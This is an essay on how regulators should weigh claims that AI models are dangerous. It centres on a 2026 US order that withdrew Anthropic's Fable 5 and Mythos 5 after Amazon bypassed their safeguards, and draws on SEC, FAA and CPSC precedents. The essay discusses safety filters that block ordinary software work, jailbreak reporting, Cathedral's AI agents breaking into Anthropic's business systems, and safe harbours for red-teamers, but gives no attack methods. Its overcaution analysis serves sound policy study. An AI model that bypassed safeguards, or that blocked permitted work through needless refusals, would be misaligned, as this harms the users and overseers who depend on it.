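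The SEC gives investors no warning. It says secrecy protects its investigation, and protects the company if the SEC decides not to act. A warning would also let insiders sell first. An AI regulator has less need to surprise the developer, and if it is worried about evidence, it can first order the developer to preserve its logs.

In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC couldn't get around the ten-day limit by issuing one order after another on the same facts, which it had done to one company for more than a year. An AI regulator's orders should have the same limit, so that only new evidence can justify an extension.

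A suspension can have lasting effects even if it expires on a fixed date. Shares listed on an exchange resume trading automatically when a suspension ends, but shares that trade over the counter, through dealers, don't. The SEC explains that a dealer must meet certain regulatory requirements before quoting them again, and if no dealer does so, shareholders may find it very hard to sell. Similarly, a small AI developer could lose its customers to another model before a suspension ends.

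### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators faced a decision with much higher stakes over the Boeing 737 MAX. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor.

On November 7 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if this happened again, but let the planes keep flying. In December the agency estimated that the system, if unchanged, could cause 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, according to FlightGlobal. The agency's head later told Congress that the FAA had believed the directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported.

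That belief depended on pilots reacting correctly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to do so within ten seconds. If the true figure had been 95, five times as many crews would have failed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

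The second crash of a 737 MAX killed 157 people in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. Some 40 countries barred the plane within days, while the FAA maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe. Canada joined the ban on March 13 because satellite data showed "possible but unproven" similarities between the crashes, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The FAA grounded the plane hours later, after investigators found new evidence in the wreckage.

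The other countries had good reason to act sooner. Within five months, two nearly new planes of the same model had crashed soon after take-off, and another crash could have killed well over a hundred people. The FAA told Congress that May, in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), that a commitment to "fact-based, data-driven decision making" had guided its response. But three days after the second crash, a lack of data linking it to the first was only weak evidence that the plane was safe.

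The FAA's worse mistake was relying on the directive over the winter. No 737 MAX crashed during the three days the FAA resisted a ban, but 157 people died after it decided the narrow measure was enough. The directive was cheap and looked effective, but the FAA had overestimated r. A regulator that chooses a filter over withdrawing a model can make the same mistake, so it should have independent testers try to break the filter and be ready to withdraw the model if the filter fails.

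The eventual grounding order is a good model for written reasons. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) takes up two pages of the Federal Register. It sets out both crashes and the new evidence, and describes a shared cause as only a possibility that needed investigation. It let planes already in the air land, allowed for some flights without passengers, and included notice that anyone affected had 60 days to ask a court to review it. But it had no expiry date, and the FAA didn't lift it for 20 months.

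### The case for the June order

Most of the milder measures need the developer's cooperation, and officials say Anthropic wouldn't give it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company's initial position was to do nothing because this was "not a real issue". Anthropic's side disputes that. If the officials are right, they had few options left, because a regulator can't retrain Anthropic's classifiers itself.

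They also acted when a withdrawal caused relatively little disruption, because Fable 5 had been out for three days and few companies had come to depend on it. Even Alex Stamos, who organised the security experts' open letter against the controls, said it was lucky the model had been public so briefly. He thought pulling the older Opus 4.8 would have caused serious failures at companies around the world.

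Officials feared that the bypass might unlock all of Mythos's hacking ability, which would make H very large. If Anthropic really had refused to act, a withdrawal for a few days would have been a reasonable response to that fear. The order may also have led to the new filter, since Anthropic considered the finding minor and might otherwise not have acted on it.

### The case against it

Stamos used to run security at Facebook and now works for Corridor, an AI security startup, so he has a professional interest in access to good models. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 security leaders had signed the letter by June 16, including a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Stamos repeated the letter's argument that other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. He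 added that Amazon hadn't claimed it could get Fable 5 to search a huge codebase and build complete attacks, which is what Mythos does unusually well.

If Stamos is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could use another model. In the invented example, lowering r from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the threshold for withdrawal from about 8% to 67%. Anthropic's later comparison tests support him on what Amazon had found, but they don't show how much further the technique could have gone.

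In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a UK government test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier version, in three. He doesn't claim that the models are equally good, and ten attempts would be too few to show that. He also concedes that export controls can gain some time.

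Defenders lost a valuable tool. Krikorian writes that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. But he also reports that by late May, maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects. Many defenders therefore had plenty of known flaws to work on during the 18 days the models were offline, and probably lost less than the critics suggest.

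### Whether the June order was proportionate

The order did badly on fairness. By Anthropic's account, it had 90 minutes and received only verbal evidence, and Lutnick's letter gave no specifics. The restrictions applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The controls lasted about 11 business days, barely longer than an SEC suspension can last, but nobody knew at the start that they would end so soon.

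Officials gave different conditions for lifting the restriction. David Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak, but it couldn't harden the government's systems, and guardrails nobody can bypass are probably impossible.

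Two weeks into the controls, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) observed that even the administration didn't seem to know what standard a company had to meet. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked about the standard on June 18. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order.

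Stamos contrasted this with a grounded Boeing plane, saying that Boeing knows why the FAA grounded it and exactly what to do to get it flying again. He was right about the reasons, but the 2019 order said only that the FAA would lift the ban when it was no longer necessary, so Boeing didn't get precise instructions on the first day either.

The order was also too broad. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, and taking Mythos 5 away from its vetted users did not address that problem. Including Mythos 5 would make sense only if officials had another concern, such as the suspected Chinese access to it. The June 26 letter shows that the Commerce Department could exempt named organisations, and it could have done so on June 12.

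On the public evidence, officials were right to demand quick action but wrong to force both models offline for everyone without stating the conditions for restoring them. A proportionate order would have given Anthropic a day or two to block the technique, even crudely, and let vetted defenders keep using Mythos 5. It could have threatened to suspend Fable 5 if the company refused or the block failed. A secret test result showing that the bypass reached Mythos's most dangerous abilities would change this judgement about Fable 5, but the order should still have included reasons and an expiry date.

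### What the filter cost

Anthropic's new classifier was much less disruptive than a withdrawal, but it blocked more harmless requests than before, and Anthropic didn't say how many more. After the relaunch, it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reported complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters were blocking ordinary software work. People with complaints are the most likely to post, so this doesn't show how common the problem was. Each block also does limited harm, because Opus 4.8 answers instead.

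Even a filter with a low error rate can block many harmless requests when most requests are harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 20 million coding requests a day and that one in 10,000 comes from an attacker. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops about 2,000 harmful requests and 200,000 harmless ones a day. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $10 of a programmer's time, these errors cost about $2 million a day.

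Anthropic reduced the problem on September 1 by releasing Fable 5.1. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then some customers were already looking for alternatives. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

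A mild measure can become expensive if nobody removes it. A filter that costs $2 million a day costs as much over 180 days as withdrawing the model for 18 days at $20 million a day. A regulator that asks for a filter should therefore set a date to review it, as it would for a suspension.

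## Publicity, penalties for false claims and protection for honest ones

While a regulator is still testing a claim, it has to decide what to tell the public. An announcement can hurt a developer that did nothing wrong and prompt attackers to look for the flaw. But if the regulator says nothing, users stay uninformed about a danger that may be real, and people with a stake in the outcome can shape what the public hears. In June the public learned about the Fable 5 claim mostly from unnamed officials, David Sacks's post and Anthropic.

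If the claim is still private and officials haven't restricted the model, they should usually say nothing until they have a result. Once the claim is public or a restriction is in force, they should publish a short statement of what they have checked, what they haven't, and when they will say more. On June 12 officials could have written this without revealing anything about the method: "A company has reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. We do not yet know whether it gives attackers anything new."

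Careless wording can now be very expensive. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of about $2 trillion, so a statement that moves the share price by 1% changes the company's value by about $20 billion. Days later, the security company Alt Security took its findings to Newsweek. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported dozens of flaws in software built around a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Some of the software was Amazon's, and the researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. A regulator describing such a finding should name the product the researchers tested, which may not belong to the best-known company involved.

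### Section 6(b) and the sleeper deaths

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees products such as toys and power tools, has unusually strict rules about naming companies. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act (*Public disclosure of information* in the U.S. Code), the CPSC must normally give a manufacturer 15 days' notice, a summary and a chance to comment before it publishes information that identifies the company. It must also take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair.

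If the company says the information is wrong and the CPSC disagrees, the agency must give it another five days' notice. The company can then ask a federal court to block publication by arguing that the CPSC didn't take those reasonable steps. The agency can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. The notice rules don't apply when the agency has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule.

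Consumer groups argue that section 6(b) leads to deaths. *Delay and Secrecy* (Gregg, 2019), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a CPSC warning about "inclined sleep products" for babies that didn't name the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, although the agency knew of at least 19 deaths connected with it. Agency staff then accidentally sent unredacted data to the magazine Consumer Reports. The CPSC and Fisher-Price named the sleeper the day before the magazine published its findings, and Fisher-Price recalled it four days after the article. A congressional investigation in 2021 emphasised section 6(b)'s role, according to Consumer Reports' *CR supports CPSC proposals to reduce corporate secrecy about safety risks*.

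Peter Feldman, who became the CPSC's acting chairman in 2025, rejects this argument. In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman* (2023), he pointed out that the agency can publish a warning in as little as 24 hours if it makes a health and safety finding. By his count, the agency had issued 25 warnings without the company's agreement in two years, compared with few or none from 2013 to 2016. CPSC (2026) reported another record after his first year in charge.

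The company has to go to court and show that the agency was careless, so Gregg overstates the company's power by calling it a virtual veto. The law was also much the same in years with no such warnings as in years with many, so the agency's willingness to act clearly matters. But Feldman's counts don't show how many warnings staff delayed or made vague to avoid a fight. An official may face a lawsuit for wrongly naming a product, but hardly anyone notices a warning that was too general.

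The dispute continues. In August 2025 the CPSC withdrew proposals to loosen its regulation under Section 6(b), and wrote in *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025) that it didn't think the regulation barred it from naming products. A year later the National Association of Manufacturers asked for a set procedure for determining hazards before the agency issues warnings on its own, Product Safety Letter reported.

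An AI regulator should keep the notice period but make it much shorter. A day is enough for a developer to point out, for example, that the transcript came from a different model, and officials should publish on schedule unless the developer identifies a specific error. They should also copy the part of section 6(b) that requires the CPSC to retract a misleading statement in a manner equivalent to the original. A correction in an annual report won't reach the same people as a cabinet secretary's announcement that a model is dangerous.

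### SaferProducts.gov

The CPSC also runs a public database, SaferProducts.gov, that contains unverified reports. Congress exempted these reports from section 6(b) and gave them a faster process. A person reporting harm must identify the product, describe the harm, leave contact details and confirm that the report is true to the best of their knowledge. The CPSC then has five business days to send the report to the manufacturer, and must normally publish it within ten more. It also publishes the manufacturer's comments if the manufacturer asks, and doesn't share the name of the person who made the report with the manufacturer without that person's written consent.

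If someone tells the CPSC before publication that a report is materially inaccurate, the agency can delay publishing it by up to five more days. If the agency agrees, it can reject the report, correct it or add information. If it finds the error after publication, it must correct the report within seven business days.

The process doesn't always work that smoothly. In 2011 a company had to sue to keep a report about an infant's death out of the database, and a federal judge blocked the report, ruling that publishing it would be misleading. The judge also let the company litigate in secret, as "Company Doe", so the public couldn't follow the argument. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the secrecy had been wrong.

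A public database of unverified reports works better for strollers than for AI jailbreaks. A parent who reads a report can stop using the stroller, and the report doesn't help anybody cause more accidents. A published jailbreak, however, shows readers how to repeat it. An AI database should therefore list the model, the general kind of harm and the status of the investigation, but leave out the prompts.

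### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The claim concerned company systems, not a model. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through outside sales, personnel and IT software. Cathedral said they had reached pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

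Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems. It said the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights, and that it shut off Cathedral's access on the day it received the report. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data, in line with good research practice. When Chowdhary wrote, Cathedral's report was still a draft and no outside party had confirmed either account.

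Anthropic's admission settles that the agents got in, because the company had no reason to invent an intrusion into its own systems. Its denial about the weights and Cathedral's description of what it took both need checking against access logs. The 12-hour figure is also uncertain. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up. Both claims can be true if Cathedral counted the 12 hours from when it began on the route that worked.

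Cathedral had plenty to gain from attention. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency founded it months earlier, and Tangermann reports that investors already valued it at $1.4 billion. At least three federal agencies were its customers, so the government wasn't a neutral audience either. An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That is a fair worry about Anthropic's suppliers, but it would be no basis for restricting Claude, because nobody had tested what Claude would do for an attacker.

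A regulator could have summarized the affair accurately by saying that the company confirms the intrusion, the two sides dispute what it exposed, and the report contains no evidence about any model's safeguards.

### What the SEC pays for

The SEC's whistleblower programme is the best-known attempt to reward useful claims without paying for useless ones. It pays only for tips that contain original information and lead to a successful case. The tip must also have caused the SEC to open or expand an investigation, or contributed significantly to one already under way. Anonymous sources can qualify but must file through a lawyer, so someone accountable knows who they are.

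Paying only for tips that produce results hasn't kept the number of tips down. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received nearly 25,000 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It paid 47 people about $255 million that year, or around $5.4 million each, mostly for tips from earlier years. Awards that large can make even a hopeless tip look worth sending. Someone who thinks one tip in 100,000 earns $5 million would value each tip at $50, and AI can write one for a few cents.

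Since 2020 the SEC has been able to permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous applications for an award. In 2021 it used this power against two people who had filed hundreds. But an application is separate from a tip, and a source files it after the SEC has won a case. The bar saves the staff who decide on awards some work, but doesn't stop anybody from sending tips.

That is probably also the right choice for an AI regulator, since even someone who has been wrong 100 times may find something. The regulator can put reports from people who often send bad ones at the back of the queue and spend a minute checking each for evidence of grave harm. It would also need a way to fund rewards. The SEC pays them from a fund filled by the penalties it collects, but CAISI cannot fine anyone.

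### Lies and mistakes

Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a US federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The statement doesn't have to be under oath, so the law covers a web form, an email or a phone call to a cabinet secretary. A false statement is material if it could have influenced a decision, as a faked transcript sent to CAISI would.

Omissions are harder to prosecute, because leaving out a fact is generally this crime only if the person had a duty to disclose it. Regulators should therefore ask direct questions. A rival that volunteers one successful transcript without mentioning 299 failures may have broken no law, but if the regulator asks on a form how many attempts it made and it writes "one", it has lied. Requiring a certification like the one drug petitioners sign would have a similar effect.

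Regulators should penalize only claims that the person making them knows to be false, because penalizing honest mistakes would silence people whose warnings are worth hearing. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model gives useful help with a pathogen. A regulator would badly want to know. But if a mistaken report carried a $50,000 fine, the researcher would face an expected fine of $35,000 for reporting and gain little from it. A rule against lying would not penalize this researcher, as long as the report described the doubt honestly.

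Honest errors are also common in claims that are partly or wholly true. MedSec and Muddy Waters misread the error messages on a defibrillator, yet the flaw they described in the home monitor was real. A jailbreak that works one time in 20 will often fail when a tester tries it. If a regulator treated every failure to reproduce a result as evidence of fraud, it would punish people for bad luck or because the developer had quickly fixed the flaw.

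A rival can avoid lying by choosing not to find out the truth. For example, it might not run a comparison model because it suspects the result would undermine its complaint. American courts generally treat someone who believes a fact is very probably true, and deliberately avoids confirming it, as if they knew it. Regulators can also fairly hold a large company that signs a statement about its tests to a higher standard of care than a student, for instance by making the company pay for the regulator's testing if it was reckless.

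California's SB 53 already makes this kind of distinction for developers. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It would be odd to give the people who report on developers less protection for honest mistakes.

### Permission to test

An honest researcher can still get into trouble for how they found a problem. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards, which anyone checking for jailbreaks has to do. The developer can close the account in the middle of a test, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit under computer-crime or copyright law.

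In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise by developers not to sue over good-faith research. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a commitment not to close researchers' accounts, with independent review of any closures. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

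Existing protections for good-faith researchers are incomplete. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but that doesn't stop companies from suing. The policy was also written for ordinary security flaws, and a model that gives advice about poisons may not have one. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research into AI models' harmful behaviour from the ban on breaking digital locks. One reason it gave was that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies closing their accounts, which the exemption wouldn't have prevented.

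A developer's disclosure programme can authorise testing, but the developer then decides who stayed within the rules. Cathedral worked under such a programme, according to Chowdhary, and Anthropic still complained that Cathedral hadn't disclosed all its testing. Anthropic may be right, but a company that has just suffered an embarrassing intrusion shouldn't be the only judge of whether the testers followed its rules.

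A statutory safe harbour could protect testers who use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone, keep dangerous answers private and report promptly. The regulator would decide disputes. Testers would also have to give the developer time to respond, but less than the 90 days customary for software. That period is shrinking even for software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. When the time runs out, testers should be free to publish their findings, but they should never publish the method for the gravest dangers.

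Competitors should get this protection too, but with limits, because a rival could collect a model's answers to train its own and call it safety research. The number of requests helps to distinguish the two. A safety test of ten tasks, each tried 300 times in each of four versions, takes 12,000 requests, while Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models. A rival that wants protection could register its test in advance and agree to delete the answers once the regulator has a copy.

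### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Critics also risk being sued. St. Jude sued MedSec and Muddy Waters within two weeks of their report. Even if a small organisation wins a defamation suit, its defence can cost more money than it has. California and many other states let someone sued over statements to the government ask for an early dismissal and recover legal fees, but there is no equivalent federal law.

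A company can make its critics hire lawyers without suing them, by subpoenaing them in another case. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind them. Encode, another of the nonprofits, objected that OpenAI had also demanded its private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was supporting at the time. It is reasonable to ask who pays for a critic's work, and a regulator needs to know. The regulator can ask on one line of a form and keep the answer confidential, which is much cheaper for everyone than a subpoena.

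### Employees who report their own company

Insiders can lose more than outsiders by reporting a danger, and for an unreleased model they may be the only source. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report that the company is breaking the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. These employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

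The act's rules on proof protect employees fairly well. An employee who sues has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The law is weaker on who gets this protection. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors, and it may leave out an engineer on another team who happens to see an alarming result. It protects reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Cal OES, which runs the reporting portal, isn't on that list, so an employee who used the portal might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

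Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities or failures to respond to a substantial danger, even if no law had been broken. Companies couldn't use non-disclosure agreements or forced arbitration to get around it. Congress does not appear to have passed it, so most American AI workers outside California must rely on various older laws, few of which protect reports of dangers that break no law.

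The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers, contractors, shareholders and suppliers who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, whatever their motives. It also requires EU countries to have penalties for people who knowingly report false information. An American statute could use the same two rules, and the EU's wording about motives would be especially useful for business partners like Amazon.

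### A public record of who was right

Criminal cases over false warnings will always be rare, because prosecutors have to prove what somebody knew. Concern for reputation can deter more false warnings, but only if someone keeps track of how each source's claims turn out. A public record would list each claim that a regulator has examined, the date, the kind of source, its declared interests and the result. The result needs separate entries for whether the model has the claimed ability, whether its safeguards can be bypassed and whether there is any capability gain. For Amazon's report, these entries would be "not disputed", "bypass confirmed" and "none found, in the developer's own tests".

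The record should also include developers' statements. If a company denies a jailbreak and testers then reproduce it, the next official to hear a denial from that company should know about the earlier one.

The SaferProducts.gov law is a modest precedent. It requires the CPSC to tell Congress each year how many reports it received, posted, and corrected or removed, though the CPSC doesn't score the people who sent them. An AI record could name companies but identify individuals by code, and only the record's keeper would know who they are.

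The regulator that decides on restrictions shouldn't keep the record, because it would be judging its own decisions. A government that has pulled a model off the market has little desire to write "not confirmed" beside the claim that prompted the withdrawal. An inspector general could keep the record, or an outside body such as CERT/CC with several years of guaranteed funding. Whoever keeps it would also need the right to see classified results and to publish at least the outcome.

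A source's track record would be misleading at first, when it rests on only a few claims. Suppose 15% of all claims prove true, and officials treat every new source as if it had already made 20 claims, three of them true. If a source then gets three out of four right, its estimated rate is 6 out of 24, or 25%. If it gets 30 out of 40 right, the estimate rises to 33 out of 60, or 55%. The starting figures are a matter of judgement, but they keep officials from trusting a new source too much after one lucky guess.

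People would certainly try to game the scoring system. A company could report 50 trivial jailbreaks to build an excellent score, then use that score to make one false alarm about a rival's launch more credible. Scoring minor and serious claims separately, and counting 50 versions of one jailbreak as a single claim, would make that harder. Someone with a bad record could come back under a new name, as Joshua Mitts found that some short sellers did, or pass a claim to a friendly security company. Whoever keeps the scores therefore has to check identities and ask who paid for the work. A developer could also patch a flaw before the tester arrived and have the claim marked false. Such a claim should instead be recorded as "not tested on the reported version", which should not count against anyone.

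The most harmful effect might be that honest people keep quiet to protect their scores. A researcher with a perfect record has a reason not to report a frightening result that is only 20% likely to be real. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking sources how confident they are and grading the number. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. If the danger turns out not to be real, a researcher who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.04, and a rival who gave it a 95% chance scores about 0.90. On average, sources get the best score by stating what they really believe, so the researcher can report the doubtful result with little risk to their reputation.
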